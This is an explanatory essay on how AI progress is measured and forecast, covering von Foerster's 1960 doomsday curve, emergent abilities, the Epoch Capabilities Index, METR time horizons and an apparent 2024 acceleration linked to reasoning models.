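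Even a good test can show different trends in different units. If the side of a square grows steadily from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 metres, its area accelerates, growing from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 square metres. Test scores can instead make progress seem to stall. An AI system that improves from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% gains nine points and then less than one, but its errors fall tenfold each time.

Any benchmark score must also flatten as it approaches 100%, whatever happens to the underlying ability. Ge and colleagues explain that METR designed its time horizon partly to avoid this ceiling.

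Even the inflection point of an S-curve depends on the scale of the plot. The values in the last column of the logistic table fall from the start, so on a logarithmic scale the curve bends downwards throughout and has no inflection point. Someone who dates an inflection point in AI progress should therefore state both the measure and the scale.

The choice of unit matters for METR's data too. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 software tasks, estimating this relationship from the data instead. They found that the assumption held fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although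 both are tenfold increases.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, has an estimated time horizon of about 4 minutes, which is inside the flat stretch. If models improved steadily in the difficulty of the tasks they could handle, their time horizons in minutes would grow quickly through this stretch, and then progress would appear to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates predict results on tasks not used for fitting better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison. But their finding means that faster growth in time horizons may not reflect faster growth in the difficulty of tasks models can handle. A trend break is more convincing if it appears in several units, especially if the researchers chose those units before seeing the result.

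### A curve that reaches infinity

Hyperbolic growth produces a singularity in the mathematical sense. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = 0.1x², where dx/dt is the growth per unit of time. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, which rises as x grows. It is 10% when x is 1, 20% when x is 2 and 100% when x is 10.

The solution is x = 10 / (10 − t). At time 5, x is 2. At time 9 it is 10, at time 9.9 it is 100, and at time 10 the formula divides by zero and x is infinite. The first doubling takes 5 units of time, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. This is the pattern of Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next. An exponential that keeps growing at the same initial 10% rate reaches only about 2.7 by time 10.

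On a logarithmic scale, the hyperbola bends upwards where the exponential is straight, but early on the two are hard to tell apart. At time 2 the hyperbola is at 1.25 and the exponential at 1.22, so a modest measurement error would hide the difference, even though the hyperbola reaches infinity eight units of time later and the exponential never does. Researchers who must choose between such curves on early data need some independent reason to think that growth feeds on itself in the way a hyperbola requires.

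No real quantity becomes infinite, so a fitted formula with a finite-time singularity must stop working before the date of the singularity. The singularity doesn't show when or how the formula will fail.

### The end of the world on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published an article by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning nearly two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

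Their argument began with the difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows a logistic curve. People can communicate and cooperate. The authors proposed that a larger population cooperates more effectively against nature and so grows faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes this as dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k), where N is the population, a₀ is a constant and the best-fitting k is about 1. Growth is then proportional to roughly the square of the population, as in the worked example above. The solution that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted was:

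N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November. Population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming the exact day was a joke. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never revealed whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. An early draft in his papers had humanity "choke" to death, but the published version said our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

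The mathematics was serious all the same. The formula can be compared with the dates at which world population passed round numbers, as given in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026):

| Year | Formula (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
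| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

For more than thirty years after the formula was published, the real population was larger than it predicted, even though the formula's curve was heading for infinity. During the 1970s and 1980s, the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), which says the population fell below the curve from about 1993. Willms still puts the population above the curve in 1994. The two sources differ very little, because the population and the curve were crossing at about that time.

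By then the growth rate had contradicted the forecast for decades. The formula required annual growth to rise from about 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1994 and 10% in 2017. The actual rate peaked in the early 1960s and then fell, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," Cohen told Popular Science. The total kept pace with the formula for another thirty years because it had started above the curve and was still growing quickly, so the forecast looked successful to anyone watching only the total.

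About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. The latest United Nations projection, reported in Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), is that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline. Some press coverage still confused the curves. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describes the model as exponential, but an exponential curve stays finite at every date, so it could not have supplied one for the collapse.

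The forecast failed because it rested on a wrong explanation of the growth. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that population had boomed mainly because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive. That effect runs out, since death rates can fall only so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Contraception, education and city life lowered birth rates further. The formula's feedback loop required growth to keep speeding up as population rose, but the actual growth came from a one-time change from high death rates to low ones. Spears says population specialists knew this in 1960, and some of them wrote to *Science* calling the forecast absurd.

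Von Foerster and his colleagues predicted that population would approach infinity only if it kept growing as it had for two millennia, and they recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level to prevent this. The global birth rate is now slightly below half the 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, though no world authority coordinated the decline.

The 5.5-year error margin measured how precisely the data fixed the date, assuming the hyperbola was the right curve. It did not include the far larger risk that the curve was wrong. The paper offered reassurance by calculating that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, but this shows only that the same curve had fitted for a long time.

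Population growth fell behind the formula before it met a physical limit. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time remaining, so from the spring of 2025 the population would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy lasts. The curve was bound to fail by then, but it failed about thirty years earlier, when the planet could still feed more people. Kurzweil's extrapolations and the hyperbolas that economists have fitted to world output could also fail before they meet a physical limit. To judge whether such a curve will continue, a forecaster has to examine the process that drives it, as the demographers did when they counted births and deaths separately.

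## Was ChatGPT a sudden jump in capability?

People who say that AI made a sudden jump usually mean the release of ChatGPT. Public use of language models jumped that week, but their abilities had been rising for years, and the model behind ChatGPT had finished training months before the release. The larger measured improvement came in March 2023 with GPT-4, which was at most about a year and a half ahead of trend.

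### Model, training and interface

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it could often attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. The GPT-3.5 series followed, trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to AIwire (2022). OpenAI later described GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the computing system it had rebuilt for its larger projects.

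A model with only this training continues the text it is given, and the continuation may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT, which Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue* dates to January 2022. People wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly.

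This training made models much more useful without making them much more knowledgeable. Human raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to answers from far larger models. But GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams hardly changed when OpenAI later gave it the same kind of training.

ChatGPT added a free chat page to a model built largely with existing methods. OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch that it had taken a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 and fine-tuned it with InstructGPT's methods, adding examples of dialogue. VentureBeat reported at the time on davinci-003, another new model in the GPT-3.5 series that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. Developers could therefore use a closely related model without going through ChatGPT.

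The public adopted ChatGPT much faster than GPT-3. Thompson (2022) says in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that GPT-3 gained a million subscribed users within two years. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million within two months. Taken at face value, ChatGPT reached its first million almost 150 times faster, and no test score improved by anything close to that factor. However, a free web page and a subscription are not quite comparable.

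Specialists were surprised too. Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist, wrote in Communications of the ACM that he was "astonished" that ChatGPT could pass his programming course. *Emergence* (2025) describes how language models suddenly seemed to have abilities that some people had thought were a decade away. This surprise shows that expectations were badly out of date, but it doesn't show when the abilities arrived. Many people were seeing for the first time abilities that language models had had for months.

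### How much better was each model?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the best outside language model that had no special tuning for each test:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) | 85.5% | 95.3% | 84.2% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 92.0% | 58.8% |
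| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% | 26.2% |

On three of the four tests, GPT-3.5 scored about the same as a rival model. Google's U-PaLM, which few people outside research have heard of, slightly outscored it on MMLU. ChatGPT's underlying model was therefore ahead of other models in programming but otherwise fairly ordinary for its time.

GPT-3 had scored about 44% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The error rate fell from 56% with GPT-3 to 30% with GPT-3.5 and 13.6% with GPT-4. It roughly halved each time, although the first halving took nearly two years and the second about one. The gain in school mathematics looks larger, but OpenAI had included some of that test's practice problems in GPT-4's training.

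The most famous comparison is the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, around the 10th percentile of human candidates, and GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th. The 85-point gain overtook about 80% of candidates, which illustrates Sandberg's point about the narrow range of human ability. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing section of an American graduate admissions test, where both scored 4 out of 6, or on Codeforces, a programming competition, where both came in the bottom 5%.

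The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI showed people both models' answers to 5,214 user requests, and they preferred GPT-4's answers on 70.2% of them. OpenAI said at GPT-4's launch that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation but appears once a task is complex enough.

GPT-4's loss was also close to what smaller models implied. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, and training reduces it. OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is training compute and a, b and c are constants, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss on a body of computer code, and the prediction was very accurate. This is strong evidence against a jump in loss, but weaker evidence about particular skills. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results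 on most of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, quite well, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. It also reported one task, Hindsight Neglect, on which bigger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

METR estimates time horizons of roughly 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was the larger one, nearly sevenfold in about a year.

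### What a technological jump looks like

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) offers a way to judge such a step. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the previous trend and measures its size in years. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is more than ten years and large if it is at least 100.

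The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. They found 88 substantial discontinuities, but many were in trends so noisy or sparse that a surprising point meant little. Only ten events produced a large jump clearly outside the earlier trend, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, 12 in 38 is at best an upper limit on how common such jumps are.

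*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the circumstances of the ten discontinuities. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, seems to have been built largely because its designer thought it was a good idea.

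The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a better guide to AI. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but none could make the crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles. By then aeroplanes were far faster than ships, so the record speed for crossing the ocean rose about fourfold. Gradual progress in range and speed had produced a real jump in how fast people could cross.

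The choice of measure also mattered. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was far faster than a ship for a short message, but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Trends in narrow features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A jump is therefore more likely to appear on a single benchmark than in AI ability as a whole.

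An advance's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. The two AI trends in the study also had no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, even though one included AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the modern enthusiasm for neural networks.

By the same method, METR's time horizon doubled about every 11 months from GPT-3 in mid-2020 to GPT-3.5 in early 2022. Another year at that rate would have brought it to about 77 seconds, but GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, roughly 18 months ahead of that rate. However, a rate based on two models is unreliable. Measured from GPT-3 straight to GPT-4, the doubling time is about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend and suggests that GPT-3.5 was late rather than that GPT-4 was early.

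Neither reading comes near ten years, but ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast. At the slower rate, GPT-4 would have needed a time horizon of about 41 hours, a full working week, to be ten years early. AI Impacts' thresholds can rule out a jump like the one nuclear weapons made, but not a smaller one that still mattered a great deal to users.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, even a modest jump is a reason to look for faster progress afterwards.

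### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The best-known argument for sudden jumps in AI concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., June 2022), released five months before ChatGPT, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart of test scores against training compute, the line stays near zero, or near the score from random guessing, and then rises sharply.

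"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) gave dozens of examples of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, but the version with 13 billion parameters scored much higher. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more clearly did. If this pattern is real and general, developers cannot tell what the next model will do by studying the last one.

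In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that much of the effect comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose that a problem has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself ten times, or p^10:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Whole answers right |
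|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on individual digits rises steadily toward 100% seems to learn arithmetic suddenly when researchers count only whole answers. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that has a 0.5 chance of getting each digit right will get only one ten-digit answer in 1,024 completely right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

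Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of several sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The apparent jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

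"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that the choice of measure can create an apparent jump. In one experiment, simple networks learned to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly from smaller networks to larger ones. But when a photograph counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off, the ability appeared to emerge suddenly.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was improving while the scores were still flat. They thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where no long answer has to be perfect. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have some truly emergent abilities, but that researchers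 had created some of the reported ones.

### Which jumps survive a change of metric?

Smoother scoring does not always remove the jump, at least when progress is plotted against loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Both measures still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a threshold, and then improved.

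Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a mechanism that could produce such a pattern. As models grow, their results on hard questions at first get worse and then better, while their results on easy questions get better, then worse, then steadily better. The opposite trends cancel out for a while, so the overall score stays flat until results on easy questions start improving again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends, which the overall score doesn't show, to predict at what scale the jump will come.

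*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) makes the strongest case that some jumps are real. Its experiments repeated the same training with different random starting values, then tested whether the models could add numbers longer than those in their training. The models fell into two groups. The split remained under a continuous measure, the model's worst error on any one piece of the answer, so strict scoring had not created it. This suggests that a single model either learns the skill or doesn't. The share of training runs that succeed could still rise gradually with model size, but a company that trains one very expensive model at each size would see only a jump.

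*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models, which are easier to study closely but far smaller than GPT-4. The question was still open in 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* introduced emergent abilities as sudden and then explained that the suddenness is contested.

For ChatGPT, though, a real threshold would matter only if many abilities crossed it together. In the examples listed by Wei and colleagues, some abilities appear at about 10^20 calculations of training compute and others at more than 10^24, well over ten thousand times as much. Several, including four- and five-digit addition, had already appeared in the 2020 GPT-3. The thresholds also differ between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a Google model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did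 not, possibly because the Google model had better training data. Dozens of separate jumps spread over such a range would add up to a fairly smooth rise in general ability.

### Why thresholds matter anyway

The smooth measure is better for forecasting, but users often need the strict one, because an account number with one wrong digit is useless. When an answer has ten digits, raising the accuracy per digit from 0.9 to 0.99 turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works, even if the underlying improvement is smooth. The same arithmetic applies to any task with ten steps that must all succeed.

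How accurate a model needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. A programmer who can run code and see at once whether it works may be happy with a model that succeeds 35% of the time, but a patient asking about the dose of a medicine should not be. Each improvement therefore makes a model good enough for some uses and not others, and a company that watches only its own use may honestly report a sudden change. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no studies on whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds of this kind.

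The chat interface may also have lowered the standard a model had to meet to be useful. GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom of test takers on the bar exam, where each answer is final. In a conversation, a user can spot a bad answer, say what is wrong with it and ask again, so a model that is right only some of the time can still be worth using.

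## Has AI progress sped up since ChatGPT?

On most measures researchers track, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. The change came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, following a rather slow period. The evidence is strongest in programming and mathematics, and part of the apparent speed-up may come from changes in the tests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models usually outgrow a benchmark within one to three years, so a single benchmark rarely covers a long trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets around this by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the result, which gives each model one score based on nearly 40 benchmarks. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, which is critical of such measures, gives the formula behind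 it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. If α is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when it is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above.

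Epoch's software looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model and a middling model both took an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new model both took a hard one. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts the old and new models on the same scale.

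Epoch then rescales the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Zero on the index is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean a model is 20% more capable than one at 125. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7.

### The trend break of 2024

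The scores of some leading models show how uneven progress has been:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The best score rose very slowly in the 15 months after GPT-4, while talk of an inflection point was spreading. GPT-3.5's score is a rough estimate (it could be anywhere from 104 to 122), so the first rate in the table is much less certain than the others.

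Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a trend break in models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch kept only the 17 scores that set a new record and fitted one straight line to them, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. Record scores rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

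Epoch's measures of fit penalise the flexibility added by a second line and a chosen date, and two lines still scored better than one. They also scored better in 80 to 90% of 2,000 random resamples of the data, depending on the size of the penalty. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The range for the date is 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which starts more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

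This test did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted the following six months.

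Progress had sped up on three of the four measures studied: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for models trained to reason in steps ("reasoning models") and one for all other models. Several curves that keep accelerating fit individual measures almost as well. The data therefore show that progress is faster than it was, but not whether it changed pace once or is still speeding up.

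In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Its trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, implied that a record-setting model released on 3 September would score about 165, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch gave it 167. The faster rate had lasted two years, and Astra's score did not suggest a second acceleration.

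### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, the time that skilled people need for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers calculate it:

1. They collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security that a computer can score automatically. The current set has 228.
2. They pay experienced professionals to do the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They use a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Where they have no reliable timings, they rely on estimates.
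3. They run an AI agent on each task six times and check for runs in which it cheated.
4. They fit a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
5. They find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.
6. They plot the leading models by release date and fit an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent's chance of completing a task is h / (h + t), where h is the agent's time horizon and t is how long the task takes a person. If h is two hours, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

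The time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The professionals are also new to each task. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers at tasks taken from METR's code. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Doubling times

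METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives doubling times for three overlapping periods. It also compares METR's new set of tasks with the 170 it used before:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

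Some of this speed comes from the new tasks, which made the trend steeper by lowering METR's estimate for GPT-4 by 35% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. But growth since 2024 is also much faster on the old tasks, so the change of tasks did not create the acceleration.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January doubling times are probably slightly too short. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

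A bigger problem is that models are failing fewer and fewer of METR's tasks. METR needs failures on long tasks to find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50%, but only 31 of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and it has timed people on only five of those. Even in January, its range for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% task length ran from under three hours to more than twelve.

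When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's time horizon might be around 40 hours, based on its other scores, but METR's longest task takes about 30 hours. The chart therefore can't show whether time horizons have sped up or slowed down since the spring.

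METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, because many uses need a success rate above 50%. Todd put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% success but only one hour for 80%. He found the 50% figure slightly above the recent trend and the 80% figure on or slightly below it.

A commenter on the essay *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% time horizon had stalled after GPT-4, risen quickly until OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and then returned to its earlier rate. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. That is much faster than the long-run rate of about seven months, but slower than doubling every 89 days. The acceleration therefore seems to hold at the stricter 80% standard, though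 it may be smaller.

### Could the tests have created the acceleration?

On an ordinary graph, METR's time horizons curve sharply upwards, while the ECI rises in a fairly straight line. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that both show essentially the same trend on different scales. Each extra 6% of METR's tasks that a model solves roughly doubles its time horizon, so steady gains in the share of tasks solved produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

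The steeper line on a logarithmic scale is better evidence of acceleration than the raw increase in minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If every added minute were an equal gain in ability, this single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is absurd.

The essay also argues that a shared measurement problem could explain both changes in trend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Scores on these benchmarks also rise with ability about 1.5 times as steeply, on average, as scores on older ones. Epoch's formula adjusts for this with α, but the adjustment works properly only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve.

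METR's task set similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones. Its trend becomes steeper near the point where the two groups meet, when models solve about a quarter of the tasks. Steady progress could therefore look like acceleration on both measures. If so, their agreement would be only weak evidence that progress sped up. The essay calls its evidence for this explanation "far from conclusive".

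Epoch's fourth measure showed no acceleration, which fits this objection. It comes from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch suggests the lack of acceleration was because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. If Epoch is right, the acceleration is real but may be limited to the kinds of work that developers have concentrated on.

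Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, however, points to a real acceleration. On METR's old tasks, the longest time horizon rose about sevenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, from 5 minutes to 39. It rose another sevenfold in the next 11 months, reaching 289 minutes by November 2025. If improvement had been steady, the first increase should have been the faster one, because most of it fell between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

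Developers can also tune models to the kind of work that benchmarks reward. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Benchmark scores therefore exaggerate how useful agents are. But this would make progress falsely appear to accelerate only if the exaggeration were growing.

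### Why one benchmark can leap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, less than six months after the release. Over roughly the same period, the best ECI score rose only from about 159 to 167.

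The logistic curve explains much of the difference. When a model is far below a benchmark's difficulty, even large improvements barely raise its score, which is close to zero. The score rises quickly once the model gets close to that difficulty. With α set to 1, going from 0.5% to 30% takes an improvement of about 4.5 units, while going from 30% to 62.7% takes only 1.4. The first gain is about three times as large on this scale, although the two are about equal in percentage points.

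The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks that pass through this steep stretch at different times. When scores on one benchmark jump, scores on others are still near zero or already near 100%, so the index moves much more steadily. A jump on one benchmark can also reflect progress in a single skill. For example, models released in 2026 did better on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-security tasks than the earlier trend implied, while the ECI stayed on its trend.

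The software around a model also affects its score. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the puzzles, which is the same for every model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The difference between that score and the 0.5% from March reflects the change of harness as well as the progress of the models.

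### Why did the rate change in 2024?

The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the areas where Epoch found an acceleration.

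Reasoning models can also do more computation on a hard question before answering it. Developers made all these changes within a few months of one another, so Epoch can't separate their effects.

Epoch's original range for the breakpoint ended in August 2024, before OpenAI released any reasoning model. Epoch's method probably explains this apparent mismatch. It required the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in scores would push the meeting point to an earlier date.

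Epoch's later analysis used separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the other models' slower rate. The lines would cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards. Reasoning models therefore seem to have brought a modest jump as well as a faster trend.

More spending alone explains less of the speedup. Training compute had long been growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons, according to research cited in *METR Time Horizons*. From 2024, time horizons grew much faster, but the growth of compute did not speed up to match. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that developers could increase that amount many times over at modest cost.

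This can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total. The essay therefore predicts that in 2026 or 2027 time horizons will go back to doubling about every seven months. The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026, but the forecast is about METR's chart, which is no longer precise enough to test it.

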